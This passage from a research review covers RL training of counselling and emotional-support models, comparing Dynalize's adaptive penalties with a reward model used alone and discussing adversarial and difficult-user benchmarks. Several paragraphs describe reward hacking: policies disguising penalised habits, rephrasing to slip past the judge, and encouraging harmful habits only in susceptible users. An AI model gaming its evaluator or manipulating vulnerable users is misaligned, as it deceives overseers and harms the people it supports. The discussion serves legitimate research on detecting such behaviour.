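| Benchmark | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, step 200 | Dynalize, best | Dynalize, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval (counselling, 1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

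The gain at step 200 is 0.43 points in counselling and 5.7 in creative writing. Part of this gain comes from avoiding the ordinary run's later decline, which a developer with a held-out benchmark could also have avoided by stopping that run at its best checkpoint. Comparing the best checkpoints gives smaller gains of 0.23 and 3.2, which come from better learning. The policies trained with Dynalize made these gains despite receiving lower scores from the reward model. In counselling, their scores averaged 0.92 late in training, compared with 1.00 in the ordinary run.

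Late in training, Dynalize led on all five MindEval axes. About half its overall lead came from the axis for natural, concise communication, which is closest to what most of the penalties cover. Its leads on the other four axes ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 points, so the policy probably did more than stop using a few annoying phrases.

Dynalize's late lead is unlikely to come from bias in GLM 5.2, which both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, because other graders also found a lead. It was 0.45 points when graded by GLM 5.2, 0.46 by Kimi-K3 and 0.64 by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. But no psychologists compared the two policies' replies, so Dynalize's policy could still have learned a style that language models in general score highly.

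Dynalize also did better than training on the reward model alone in multi-turn conversations and with the retrained reward model. But it may have slowed overoptimisation without ending it. Between its best checkpoint and step 200, the counselling policy's score fell by 0.12 points in GLM 5.2's grades and 0.07 in the other graders', though drops this small could be chance.

The policy's habits changed more clearly. On held-out conversations, the policy showed fewer than two of the listed habits per reply, while the one trained without penalties showed more than four. This difference is weaker evidence of better counselling than the benchmark results, because the same judge counted the same habits to calculate the training reward. A policy that learned to disguise the habits would also get a lower count.

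### What a list of penalties can miss

Baldo and colleagues point out that Dynalize reacts only to patterns already visible in the policy's replies. A rare pattern may not appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues found that a policy can learn to encourage harmful habits only in susceptible users, who made up 2% of all users. If 2% of Dynalize's prompts came from such users, about 4% of 16-prompt samples would include at least two of them. A run of 200 steps has 40 samples, so GLM 5.2 would receive enough evidence for a penalty once or twice, and would still have to identify the replies as harmful.

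The judge that applies the penalties is another evaluator, so a policy can exploit it too. For example, if the judge penalizes replies that ask two questions, the policy could rephrase one as a statement, such as "I wonder what your sister would say". The reply might earn the same reward from the reward model without triggering the penalty, but the user would still have two things to answer. The judge is also the same size as the policy and from the same model family, so it may miss the same problems the policy does.

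The advantage of updating the penalty list during training is that GLM 5.2 can add a new penalty when the model disguises a flaw. The five counselling penalties for unrequested explanations, added between steps 25 and 177, may be responses to successive disguises. They could also be near-duplicates that the overlap check missed, in which case a response with one long explanation could trigger several active penalties and lose a point or more for a single flaw.

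Habits can return after a penalty ends. In the creative-writing run, GLM 5.2 wrote a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to reintroduce it at step 45. Keeping old penalties would prevent this, but it would lengthen the list that the judge must apply to every reply.

Some penalties, such as the one for inviting the person to correct an observation, may discourage good counselling, although GLM 5.2 was told not to penalise genuine quality. The counselling run produced only 20 penalties, so a psychologist could review each one before it took effect. This would take far less time than labelling thousands of replies, and a person would again decide what counts as a flaw.

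### Putting the policy with difficult users

Tencent's RLVER used a simulated user's final mood as the reward, and its models trained mostly with users who talked honestly about their problems. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Adversarial Empathy Benchmark to test these models with less cooperative users. Its six types of conversation include simulated users who manipulate the model, escalate, or press for unconditional validation. For example, an exhausted user might insist that their sister is selfish and grow angrier each time the model declines to agree. The scoring penalises formulaic replies.

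The researchers ran 480 conversations with two RLVER models and two untrained Qwen models, each with and without written reasoning. The main RLVER model, which reasoned before it replied, scored 0.963, while an untrained model of the same size scored 0.761. None of the RLVER model's conversations collapsed, and it detected users' hidden intentions at a 47% higher rate. This is evidence that RLVER taught the model more than how to please cooperative users.

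A model might improve users' moods without tracking how those moods change, so the benchmark includes an Emotional Consistency Score designed to measure tracking separately. RL made the model's replies more effective with simulated users, but its score for tracking their emotions did not differ significantly from the untrained model's (p = 0.65).

This may be because the policy learned a way of responding that lifts a simulated user's mood in almost any state. If so, it could fail with a real person whose anger at the sister has turned to guilt and who no longer wants reassurance. But the score measures only tracking that an observer can detect, and a model may respond suitably without showing how it understood the user. S K and colleagues make a similar distinction and warn that their result is not evidence about the model's internal understanding or its readiness for clinical use. With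 about 60 conversations per condition, the study could also have missed a small improvement in tracking.

The benchmark's simulated users may be easier to please than their descriptions suggest. The untrained model scored 0.761 with them, whereas Wang, Ma and colleagues reported 13.3 out of 100 for their untrained 7-billion-parameter model with users described as ordinary. The two scales may differ, but such a large gap suggests that a label like "adversarial" is a poor guide to how hard a simulated user is to satisfy.

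*When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users could be much harder to help when they behaved like the clients counsellors had described. Eight experienced counsellors first played difficult clients with Chinese emotional support systems, giving vague answers, rejecting suggestions or avoiding the real problem. In interviews, they complained that the systems often showed brief empathy and then gave advice too early, repeated stock phrases of validation, and took the client's side too strongly.

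The researchers then built a simulator that controls how much the user engages, resists and discloses. They tested 17 systems on 50 cases, with Qwen3-Max grading the conversations from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 did best overall. With ordinary simulated users, it scored close to 5 for humanlikeness, engagement and mood improvement. With difficult users, humanlikeness fell only to 4.18, but engagement fell to 1.82 and mood improvement to 1.52. A developer who tested only with ordinary users would have missed this drop, and one who graded only humanlikeness would have missed most of it.

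Part of the drop in mood is built into the simulator. At each turn, it has a 30% chance of making the user's mood worse regardless of what the system wrote, so this happens at least once in 97% of ten-turn conversations. The grades are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how often real people would feel better. The simulator also does not produce messages from people in crisis, so a good grade does not mean that a system can handle a crisis.

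Difficult simulated users can also help with training. Yang, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 generate support conversations and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on them. The table shows its grades with difficult users.

| Fine-tuning conversations | Empathy | Engagement | Mood improvement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 3.50 |
| With ordinary users | 2.60 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 3.50 |
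| With difficult users | 2.76 | 1.52 | 1.26 | 4.00 |
| A mixture of both | 2.80 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 4.00 |

Training on conversations with difficult users improved empathy and safety more than training on ordinary ones, and a mix of the two was best or tied for best on all four qualities. But the model still rarely kept difficult users engaged or improved their mood.

In the RLVER experiments, by contrast, training with a more reserved simulated user had made policies worse, probably because they succeeded too rarely to learn. Fine-tuning avoids that problem because the model imitates a stronger model's replies instead of having to discover them itself. A policy first fine-tuned on such conversations might earn enough reward from a reserved user to benefit from RL, but neither group tried this.
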